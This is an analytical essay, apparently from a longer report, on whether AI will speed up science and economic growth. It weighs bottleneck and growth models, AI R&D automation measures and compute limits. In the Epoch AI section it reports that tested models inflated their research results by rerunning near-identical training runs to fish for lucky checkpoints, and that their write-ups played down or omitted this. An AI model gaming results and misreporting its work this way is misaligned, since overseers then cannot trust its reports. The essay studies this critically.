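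Suppose the work before a drug's trials takes five years and the trials take ten. If AI did the earlier work instantly, the drug would arrive after ten years instead of fifteen, so development would be 1.5 times as fast. AI might also choose drugs that are more likely to work, so that the same number of trials produces more successful drugs. But about 58% of late-stage trials already succeed, according to Teslo's figures. Even if all of them succeeded, that stage would produce only about 1.7 times as many drugs. Earlier trials fail more often, so they have more room for improvement.

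These examples don't show how many times faster AI makes research in either field. The 88 hours can't be compared directly with the 90 years, because the agents could use everything that mathematicians had learned in the meantime, and nobody knows how much longer people would have taken to finish the proof. A speedup on one famous theorem also may not apply to the rest of mathematics. Rentosertib may have reached its trial sooner because of AI, but we can't tell how much sooner from the length of the trial.

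Pattison (2026), in *Harvard scientists describe promise and peril of accelerating technologies*, reports that a theoretical physicist used AI to finish a paper in two weeks that would otherwise have taken about four months. That is roughly eight or nine times as fast, although it is one physicist's estimate for one paper. Other researchers at Harvard used AI to scan the fine structure of brains seven times as fast. AI can therefore speed up some physical steps too, so forecasters shouldn't assume that all laboratory work will keep taking as long as it does now.

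The evidence supports very large accelerations in fields where AI can both do the work and test the results on a computer. It gives much less reason to expect them in drug development, where no one has found a substitute for observing what happens to patients. Many fields fall in between, and the average speed-up across science would depend on how much weight each field's results were given.

### Checking by people

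Jones assumes in his model that the list of research tasks stays the same while AI takes over more of it. But AI can create work for people, because someone may have to check what it produces. In his talk, Jones points out that an AI that gets 98% of the answers right does very well in an exam, but if 2% of a rocket fails, the rocket may not fly. In April 2026, he thought language models were not reliable enough to do research without people checking the important parts.

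Suppose AI takes over 90% of people's tasks, but checking its work takes people as much effort as 10% of their original tasks did. The checking doubles the work left to people, so ρ in Jones's formula rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the limit on the speed multiple falls from 225 to about 56. That would still be a huge acceleration, but only about a quarter of what would be possible without the checking.

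Theoretical computer scientists are already struggling to check all the papers that AI helps people write. STOC, one of their leading conferences, introduced experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. The rules limit each author to five submissions, make authors' names public, and require a video of an author explaining each paper. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. By November, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at each of the previous two meetings. If the same reviewers spent the same total time, each paper would get less than half as much attention as before.

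The same thing is happening at arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators saw more "thin papers of narrow scope". In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv announced what it called a stopgap limit of two papers a month per submitter, starting October 1. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152.

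These figures measure how quickly scientists produce papers, which may have little to do with how quickly science progresses. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They compare using AI to write more papers to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth. Scientists can read only so many papers, and when there are too many they tend to rely on work that is already well known, which makes new ideas harder to notice.

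Their argument that AI could slow science down is harder to establish, because it depends on how much of the slowdown comes from having too many papers, and the measures of progress are poor. By one measure, based on how later papers cite earlier ones, the AlphaFold paper wasn't a breakthrough. Mathematicians are also unlikely to miss a proof that settles a 90-year-old question, even if they have too much to read. But the argument is a good reason not to treat a doubling of submissions as a doubling of research speed.

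Oettl's presentation describes a study of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that the range of topics across science became 4.6% narrower. The scientists who gained from using AI may have differed from the others to begin with, so AI may not have caused the whole difference in output.

Unlike waiting for cells, checking is work AI can help with. STOC lets reviewers use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that use it to find mistakes in published papers. Laboratories and journals could also pay more people to check results, though Blekhman says it already takes months to find scientists willing to review a paper. How much checking limits research will therefore depend partly on whether people come to trust AI to do it.

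The Navier–Stokes proof shows how much work a reliable automatic check can save. Lean can confirm every step, so mathematicians don't have to search the agents' long argument for mistakes. They still need to make sure that Lean checked the theorem they wanted to prove, and they may want to understand why it is true. Biologists have no such program for checking an AI's claim that a drug protects the lungs, so someone has to give the drug to more patients and wait for the results.

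## Whether faster research becomes faster economic growth

A discovery adds nothing to the economy until somebody makes something with it. A better car battery needs a factory, the factory needs lithium and electricity, and drivers have to replace their cars. So even if AI made research in every field ten times as fast, the economy might grow only a little faster, because building factories, producing goods and getting people to adopt them have their own bottlenecks.

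### Double bottlenecks

Within a field, the slowest research tasks hold back progress, and across the economy, the fields that progress slowly hold back growth. Benjamin Jones, whose model of a laboratory gave the research speed multiples above, calls this the "double bottleneck" problem. Even if AI overcame the bottlenecks in designing solar cells, economic growth would still depend heavily on everything that had not improved.

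He relates this to Baumol's cost disease. When an industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheap, and people spend more of their money on things that are as hard to produce as ever. Industries with slow progress therefore make up a growing share of the economy.

Suppose an economy has two equally large industries, software and care for the elderly, and productivity in both rises by 2% a year. AI then raises productivity growth in software to 20% a year. If each industry keeps the same staff and equipment, and the elasticity of substitution between their products is one half, the economy grows by 7.4% a year in the first decade, 3.5% in the second and 2.3% in the third. After those three decades, software is 237 times as productive as at the start, but further improvements to it would add little to total output, because care is almost the only thing limiting growth.

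Benjamin Jones sees the same pattern in health. People depend on many organs, so if heart disease were cured, they would still die of cancer or dementia. Much longer lives would require progress against all of these. This gives forecasters a reason to prefer a milestone like PASTA, which covers all of science and technology, to one that covers a single field.

The historical record also gives some reason for caution. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises an article by Charles Jones of Stanford, reports that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the rate, and so did desktop computers with 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

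This record shows that an economy can become vastly better at one thing and keep growing at 2%. It can't settle what would happen if machines took over everything, because none of those inventions did. In his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones (2026) raises the possibility that great inventions kept growth from slowing down, and that AI will be the next to do so.

### Infinite software and infinite thinking

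Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) try to quantify this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat the economy as a long list of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, as in Benjamin Jones's model of research. Economists call such tasks weak links because the scarcest one limits total output.

They begin by asking what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. GDP would be multiplied by:

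(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP now spent on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2% of GDP. If σ is one half, the exponent is one, and unlimited free software makes the economy about 2% richer. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1%.

Their more ambitious example is cognitive work. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer. If AI did this third of the economy infinitely well, GDP would rise by 18% with σ at 0.3 (the formula actually gives closer to 19%). The gain increases steeply with σ. GDP would rise by 50% at 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75, and the gain would be unlimited at 1.

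An 18% gain would also raise growth only temporarily. It would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth if it arrived over ten years, or about half a point if it arrived over thirty.

But this calculation is a poor guide to the effect of AI that could do all cognitive work. It holds the output of the other tasks fixed, so the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do nothing. If they could instead do the remaining work as well as the people already doing it, and had the equipment they needed, those tasks would get 1.5 times as much labour and machinery as before, and GDP would rise by nearly 80%. Benjamin Jones's laboratory gained in a similar way when it spent the machines' budget on people.

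The calculation also leaves out invention. Infinitely productive cognitive work would include the thinking of every scientist and engineer, and forecasters expect AI to transform the economy mostly through the discoveries that come from such thinking. A sceptic can therefore cite the 18% figure against the claim that cheap office work will transform the economy, but not against PASTA.

### The evidence for a low elasticity

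Jones and Tonetti base their value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, on studies of how easily companies replace labour with capital. One review of many studies estimates the labour-capital elasticity at 0.3, and two recent papers estimate it at 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. In these studies, companies can automate new tasks in response to prices, which makes substitution easier. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits on σ.

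The share of income that American businesses pay for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, although chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If cheap computing could easily make up for a shortage of other things, companies would have bought so much of it that this share rose overall.

This is good evidence that σ is below one for earlier computers. It is weaker evidence about AI, because those computers could only calculate, and a person had to decide what to calculate. If AI can make that decision, it removes a weak link. In the formula, this would raise s rather than σ, so an economy with a low elasticity could still gain a great deal from a machine that can do most of the tasks.

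### Growth when machines take over more tasks

Jones and Tonetti's second model includes invention. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas that make machines better at every task. When a machine becomes cheaper than a person at some task, companies switch to the machine. Output rises, and the research budget rises with it, funding more ideas in a cycle that Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel.

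Two things slow the feedback loop between research and growth. First, ideas get harder to find. Once the stock of ideas has doubled, increasing it by another 1% takes eight times as much research as it did before. Second, people improve at their tasks by only about 0.5% a year, so the tasks that machines have not yet taken over hold back the rest.

How fast the economy accelerates depends on how quickly machines improve. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American private business have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs since 1950. If that gap continues, growth would rise from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 would be 13% higher than with steady 2% growth.

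In the computer industry, the machines' lead was 9.5 points. If the whole economy behaved like that industry, growth would start at 4.2%, approach 10% by 2040, and become infinite shortly before 2060. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the model stops applying at that point, but growth would already have been extraordinary for years. Jones and Tonetti regard these two futures as extremes and expect something in between.

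Their results also help assess Karnofsky's worry about the last 1%. If machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks and could never do the other 5%, the formula implies that output would rise about 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that such tasks might include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

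In their simulations, growth explodes in the distant future if past patterns continue and machines eventually take over every task, but it eventually sinks towards 0.5% a year if people always do the last 3%. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. The last few percent of tasks might therefore decide whether growth ever explodes, and this century's growth figures wouldn't show which way it would go. In the faster scenario, which is based on the computer industry, the last 3% would matter within a few decades, because leaving them to people would prevent an explosion around 2060.

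### How firm the numbers are

Jones and Tonetti mark their paper as preliminary, and its estimates have changed between versions. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces a February abstract that put the machines' lead at five points or more, on a slightly different comparison. The abstract of the March 29 version put it at three or more. In Chad Jones's slides from May 1, growth rates in the slow scenario are only about a tenth of a point higher than before. Growth in the fast scenario now starts at 4.7% and, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reaches 13% in 2040 instead of just under 10%.

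Bayesian Investor also reports that the newer version sets the elasticity, σ, at 0.2. On its own, a lower elasticity should slow growth, so other changes to the model must have more than offset this. The 0.2 value may also explain a figure in Conversable Economist, where replacing cognitive labour worth half of all inputs raises GDP by 19%, because the formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

The weakest part of the evidence is the history of automation. To estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far companies had automated them. They call this their "heroic measurement". It gives an estimate that machines take over about 2% of people's remaining tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the lowest value for the machines' lead in private business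 would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, leaving little evidence that automation drove past growth.

Any elasticity well below one implies that weak links slow an explosion down, so that broad finding does not depend on the chatbot. The specific dates do depend on it, so 2060 is at most an illustration.

### How a little automation could produce explosive growth

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a far more dramatic conclusion. It looks for the conditions under which growth would keep accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate.

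Their condition depends on what happens when someone spends an extra dollar on chips. The chips run more AI workers, some of which produce goods and services while others do research that leads to better algorithms, better chips and other new technology. All of this raises output, and people reinvest part of the increase in more AI workers. Meanwhile, diminishing returns reduce what each round of research achieves.

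Growth is explosive if a dollar spent on running AI eventually brings back more than a dollar of output. If each dollar brought back 50 cents and people reinvested everything, the original dollar would lead to two dollars in total. At 90 cents, the total would be ten dollars. At a full dollar, the rounds of reinvestment never get smaller, so the total has no limit. A small increase in automation can therefore have a very large effect when the economy is already near this threshold.

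According to their summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, three things determine whether the economy crosses it:

- The share of income that goes to labour. The more of the economy's income workers earn, the more it matters when AI takes over a given share of their tasks.
- How quickly returns to research diminish in each area of technology. If ideas run out quickly, research brings back less.
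- The share of tasks that AI does in each sector.

If the first two are estimated from past data and every sector is automated equally, AI would need to take over only 13% of tasks to make growth explosive, and 8% would be enough to double the growth rate. Automating a task in computer hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished unusually slowly.

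The best-known simulation by Davidson and colleagues assumes that AI takes over all research on AI software and 5% of tasks in other sectors. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years, which they call a singularity. Six years is about as long as one or two of the osteoporosis trials that Teslo describes. Davidson and colleagues present the simulation as a rough calculation and describe their result as "a statement about possibility".

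### Where the disagreement comes from

The main reason for the gap is the elasticity of substitution. Davidson and colleagues set it to exactly one in their basic model, so more AI work always helps, however much there is already. The table shows how much the elasticity matters when AI does tasks that account for 20% of the economy and everything else stays the same. Each figure is the new total output divided by the old.

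| Increase in AI's output at its tasks | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.6 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 1 million times | 16 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Infinite | No limit | 1.25 | 1.10 |

A feedback loop in a fifth of the economy can continue indefinitely if the elasticity is one, but it soon runs out of things to improve if the elasticity is lower. Davidson and colleagues agree that these bottlenecks are important and that the 13% threshold ignores them. They also show that growth could still be explosive if AI took over new tasks quickly enough, since each new task would give the loop something else to improve.

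Jones and Tonetti reach a similar conclusion. They estimate that American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth after 1950 if companies had automated no new tasks from then on, however good machines became at the old ones. So the two papers agree about how explosive growth could happen despite bottlenecks. Their important disagreement is about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks.

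Past growth does not fit the 13% threshold well. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines take over roughly 1.7% of people's remaining tasks in private business each year. At that rate, machines would take over 13% about every eight years and would have done so nine times since 1950, yet growth has not exploded. The comparison is rough, because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates and because AI workers may feed back into research more strongly than earlier machines did. Davidson and colleagues also warn that growth might take many decades to explode in an economy just past the threshold. Even so, the absence of explosive growth is easier to explain if the elasticity is below one.

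Diminishing returns explain less of the gap than one might expect, because both papers rely on the same 2020 study, co-written by Chad Jones, of whether ideas are getting harder to find. Davidson and colleagues also use separate estimates for AI software.

A less obvious difference, which matters more for science-automation milestones, is that research in Jones and Tonetti's model uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines take over work in laboratories and restaurants at the same pace. The model therefore cannot represent an economy in which AI does all the research while people still do most other work. Forecasters of PASTA most want to know about this situation, and Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation models a version of it.

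Neither calculation accounts well for time spent waiting. Jones and Tonetti assume that adding enough people or machines can always get more of a task done, which is not true of a drug trial. Their model could therefore be too optimistic about what happens once machines have taken over every task, even if it is too pessimistic about how soon they will do so.

Bayesian Investor thinks the pessimism is the larger error, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that the elasticity "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at the tasks needed for economic growth, except perhaps professional sport and some care of dementia patients.

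This correctly identifies the slow improvement of people as what slows growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. But the elasticity would still matter if energy or land became the weak link, because it would determine how much other inputs could make up for the shortage. Bayesian Investor itself expects limits on energy after 2030. The date for robots is also doubtful. The post bases it partly on how quickly AI has learned to do longer tasks on a computer, and assumes that physical tasks will follow. Lee forecast far slower progress in the debate with Cotra.

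### Coey's criticisms of the weak-links model

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, complains that nothing about Jones and Tonetti's model is especially "AI" and that its parts would have been familiar to an economist ten years ago. Coey's essay, published on March 11, responds to an earlier version of the paper, in which Jones and Tonetti predicted that AI would make output 4% higher by 2040. Coey suggested several changes, most of which are still missing from the March 29 version.

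One change to the model would be to let inventors aim at bottlenecks. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, if a shortage of electricians held up the economy, inventors would try to build a robot electrician, because anyone who succeeded could become very rich. The model includes part of this incentive, because high wages for electricians make companies willing to use expensive machines. But it leaves out the inventors' response, which could lead to the last tasks being automated much sooner than past patterns suggest. However, strong incentives don't guarantee success. Drug trials are still slow, even though companies have had excellent reasons to shorten them for decades.

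Coey also wants the model to separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so that AI could improve itself. Jones and Tonetti still model only one kind of idea. Davidson and colleagues separate research on software, hardware and other technology, and much of the acceleration in their model comes from that separation. But their main results leave out bottlenecks, so a forecaster can't simply combine the two models.

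Another suggestion, which Davidson and colleagues also adopt, is to include digital workers, whose numbers grow through investment instead of births. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, adding them would matter less than it seems, because machines can already replace people at any task they are good enough to do. A billion digital workers would not relieve a shortage of people to lift patients out of bed. But they would make a large difference if, unlike earlier machines, they could learn thousands of new tasks at once.

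Coey also doubts that research will keep producing ideas in the same way once AI does some of it. AI might help scientists combine earlier work, so that new ideas don't get harder to find as quickly, or help them direct their efforts better. Jones and Tonetti assume the historical pattern continues, and Davidson and colleagues also estimate their diminishing returns from past data. But Jones and Tonetti are already generous about how well research effort is directed, because they assume that doubling research spending doubles the flow of new ideas. Trammell's argument about dividing up research gives reason to doubt that assumption.

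The last suggestion is to let people and machines do a task together. Jones and Tonetti assume that one or the other does it, so in their model a better computer never makes a nurse better at nursing. If AI made nurses twice as productive, it would strengthen a weak link without automating it, which could raise growth during the long period when people still do the hardest tasks. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them, and doesn't estimate how much faster growth would be.

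### Automation as an assumption

Both papers are about the prediction objection, and neither supports the definition objection. Jones and Tonetti could not calculate what happens when machines take over 97% or 100% of tasks unless those percentages meant something. Their instructions to ChatGPT define an automated task as one that people could do in principle but that companies get done without human involvement. The examples include fitting tyres and managing a factory, so the definition is broad enough to cover physical work.

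Like Davidson's earlier measure, it depends on a fixed list of tasks and on many judgement calls, such as whether a half-automated task counts as 35% or 85% done. A critic could reasonably say nobody can measure the percentage well enough to predict when an explosion would happen.

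## AI research as a test of both claims

People can measure automation more directly in AI research than in the economy as a whole, because researchers do most of the work on computers, which record what people and AI systems have done, and the tasks are fairly easy to count. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and has rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one.

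The work also has a physical limit. To find out whether an idea improves a model, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which takes time and many specialised chips. Even a company with infinitely clever researchers would have to wait for its training runs to finish.

AI research is an easier case for AI than most of science because it doesn't require experiments on animals or patients. If limited computing power slowed AI research even after AI had taken over the thinking, forecasters would have good reason to expect less acceleration in biology, where experiments are slower and harder to run in bulk. A large acceleration in AI research would be weaker evidence about biology, because an osteoporosis drug, for example, still has to be tested on animals and patients.

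### OpenAI's success rates

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, an account of how its AI agents were changing its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, the agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

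OpenAI's researchers had chosen to hand these tasks to the agents in the course of their work. For an earlier version of the measurement, published in September, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. OpenAI updated the method for the November publication, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

The trend is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the tasks. The success rate would rise even without better agents if researchers learned to keep the hardest jobs for themselves, but it would understate the agents' improvement if researchers became more ambitious in what they delegated. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks than before, which suggests that they had become more ambitious, at least until August.

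The 46% also excludes all the work that researchers did not give to agents. If a team gave agents half of its tasks of this length and the agents completed 46% of those, they would have done 23% of the team's tasks. Even if the agents completed every task they received, people would still have to do the other half. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

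Success also varied widely by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. An average success rate can hide the tasks that would hold up a fully automated laboratory. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

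One of those tasks may be deciding which ideas are worth trying. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. People may therefore not keep this part of the work for long.

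Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development led by its model Claude. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the human working time involved, much as Davidson weights tasks by pay, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

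The 26% and the 46% do not conflict, because Anthropic is estimating a share of all the work and OpenAI a success rate on the work it delegated. Both measures are incomplete and involve a good deal of judgement. But people can say what each one counts and what would make it rise, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that "automating research" describes nothing in particular.

### Epoch AI's test of a whole project

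An agent might complete most of the tasks it receives and still be unable to discover anything. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) tested this for Epoch AI by asking models to match a recent human discovery they had never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Each had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one, which meant thinking of ideas, writing the code, running experiments, analysing the results and trying again. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the gain from SDPO, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

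Owen and Bye (2026), in a summary with the same title, explain that Sol scored 35% on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the score fell to 15% when the methods were compared over similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, so even a useless method would sometimes score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully, which would use up some of the time automation saves.

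Knowing the published method helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, but still fell short of the paper's result. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out.

The 15% does not measure the AI's ability relative to a human researcher's, because SDPO is a published success and many human teams with 3,000 hours of chip time would presumably find nothing as good. SDPO is also a single discovery in one part of AI research, so Sol might do better or worse elsewhere.

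Epoch AI also chose the problem and the way of scoring it, which are important parts of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly criticizes AI research benchmarks in general for covering narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid this limitation by giving agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

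A forecaster who writes "AI can automate AI research" therefore has to specify whether AI must complete tasks that people give it or conduct whole projects. OpenAI's figures suggest that AI is about halfway to completing assigned tasks when they are short. Epoch AI's test suggests that models released by the summer of 2026 were much further from conducting whole projects.

### Ability and speed

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, defines its milestones by ability and separately estimates how much each would speed up AI research. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, a "superhuman coder" can do the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the best human researcher's whole job, with the same advantages in speed and cost.

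The scenario uses a "progress multiplier" to describe how much AI speeds up AI research. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company using AI makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take, so a long wait for training runs keeps it down.

However, the multiplier covers only better methods and software, which the scenario treats as about half of AI progress. The other half comes from using more computing power. If the multiplier were 25 and computing power kept growing at its old pace, overall AI progress would be about 13 times as fast.

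The forecasters guessed that a superhuman coder would bring a multiplier of about 5, and a superhuman AI researcher about 25. The definitions of the coder and the researcher don't include these numbers, so the guesses can turn out wrong.

Ability is also easier to test in advance than a multiplier. A company can give an AI system a set of research problems before anyone relies on it. To measure a multiplier, the company has to use the system and then estimate how much progress it would have made without the system.

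METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the speed-up at a leading company. The Rundown AI reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies.

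The 1.9 is not a progress multiplier, because a company's models can improve faster for reasons other than AI assistance. Lorica writes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Even that figure would need adjusting before it could be compared with the AI Futures Project's. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Researchers were already using AI then, so a comparison with no AI at all might give a higher figure. METR's estimate also includes progress from computing power, which the multiplier leaves out.

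Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also did not run a controlled experiment at the company.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for adapting a model. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

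Random assignment gives this experiment a proper comparison group, which the study of Anthropic lacked. But it compares a newer model with an older one on a single task. It also measures hours of human work, not the calendar time saved, which is what matters to critics who see waiting as a bottleneck.

The amount of code that researchers write is a poor substitute for these measurements. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total code output only by a limited amount. For example, if coding takes up half of researchers' time and they write only the code they need, even instant coding could at most double code output. If output grows much more than that, AI may have sped up the other work too, or researchers may be using faster coding to try ideas they would previously have thought too unpromising.

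### The objection from computing power

People still do much of AI research. The prediction objection concerns what would happen if AI systems could do everything that AI researchers do, but the supply of chips stayed the same. Research might become enormously faster, or the AI systems might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the sceptic's case before answering it. AI researchers cannot predict which ideas will succeed, so they have to run experiments, which use computing power. Better researchers would waste less of it, but once they had found the best use for every chip, adding more researchers would help very little. If ideas also get harder to find, each advance will need more experiments than the last, and progress will slow further.

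Economists can express this with a formula. If L is the amount of thinking that goes into AI research and K is the amount of computing power, and both start at 1, the pace of progress is:

(½L^θ + ½K^θ)^(1/θ)

As in Jones's model of a laboratory, θ measures how well an abundance of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When θ is below zero and K stays at 1, the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/θ), however large L becomes. The table gives this limit for several values of θ.

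| θ | Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible progress, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

An Epoch AI article that Davidson quotes used an elasticity between labour and capital of about 0.7, an estimate from American manufacturing. At that value, trillions of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only about six times as fast as it does now. With θ at −1, the value Jones prefers for research in general, they could only double the current rate.

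### Davidson's reply

Davidson argues that labour can substitute for computing power in AI research better than these estimates suggest. The studies behind them mostly look at changes within a year or so, when a factory that hires more workers still has the same machines. Over a longer period, the factory can reorganise to use the extra workers, and economists find that labour and capital substitute for each other more easily. AI systems that think quickly might reorganise a research company in days or weeks.

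The studies also cover only small changes, with the ratio of labour to capital typically varying by a factor of about two, whereas full automation could increase the amount of thinking a thousandfold or more. And they measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the quality of thinking matters a great deal even with the same chips.

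Another argument applies specifically to AI. AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. If they find an algorithm that does the same work with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. AI research can therefore relieve its own bottleneck, which research on washing machines can't do.

A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that better algorithms don't reduce the computing power they need. Davidson answers that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the biggest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he thinks it has not. This is a good answer, but the number of researchers also grew over those years, which may have hidden some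 of the effect.

Davidson's other main argument is less convincing. He finds it implausible that the maximum speed is less than ten times today's, because researchers with unlimited time to think could design much better experiments, stop bad ones early, test ideas on smaller models and improve every part of the software. These are real possibilities, but the sceptic disputes how much they would add. Davidson bases the figure on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not on a measurement.

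A commenter on Davidson's essay raises a different objection to the formula. The commenter imagines an AI company with all its present chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal employee. With a similar θ, the formula implies that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make Bob's company only about four times as fast. Real companies are already far more than four times as fast as Bob's. The maximum therefore depends on the assumption that thinking and computing power are equally important at the start, and nobody has shown that they are. If chips are already the scarcer of the two, the true maximum could be lower than in the table.

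Davidson concludes that θ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that limits on computing power would do little to slow the early stages of the feedback loop. That seems slightly optimistic. With a thousand times as much thinking, the formula gives research about 10 times as fast when θ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast when it is 0. With 100,000 times as much, the figures are about 20 and 316.

Davidson puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion" at 10–40%. He means at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. So although he argues against the objection, he thinks an explosion on this scale probably won't happen. A tenfold acceleration would be much easier to achieve, and limited computing power is a weaker reason to doubt it.

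### What has happened so far

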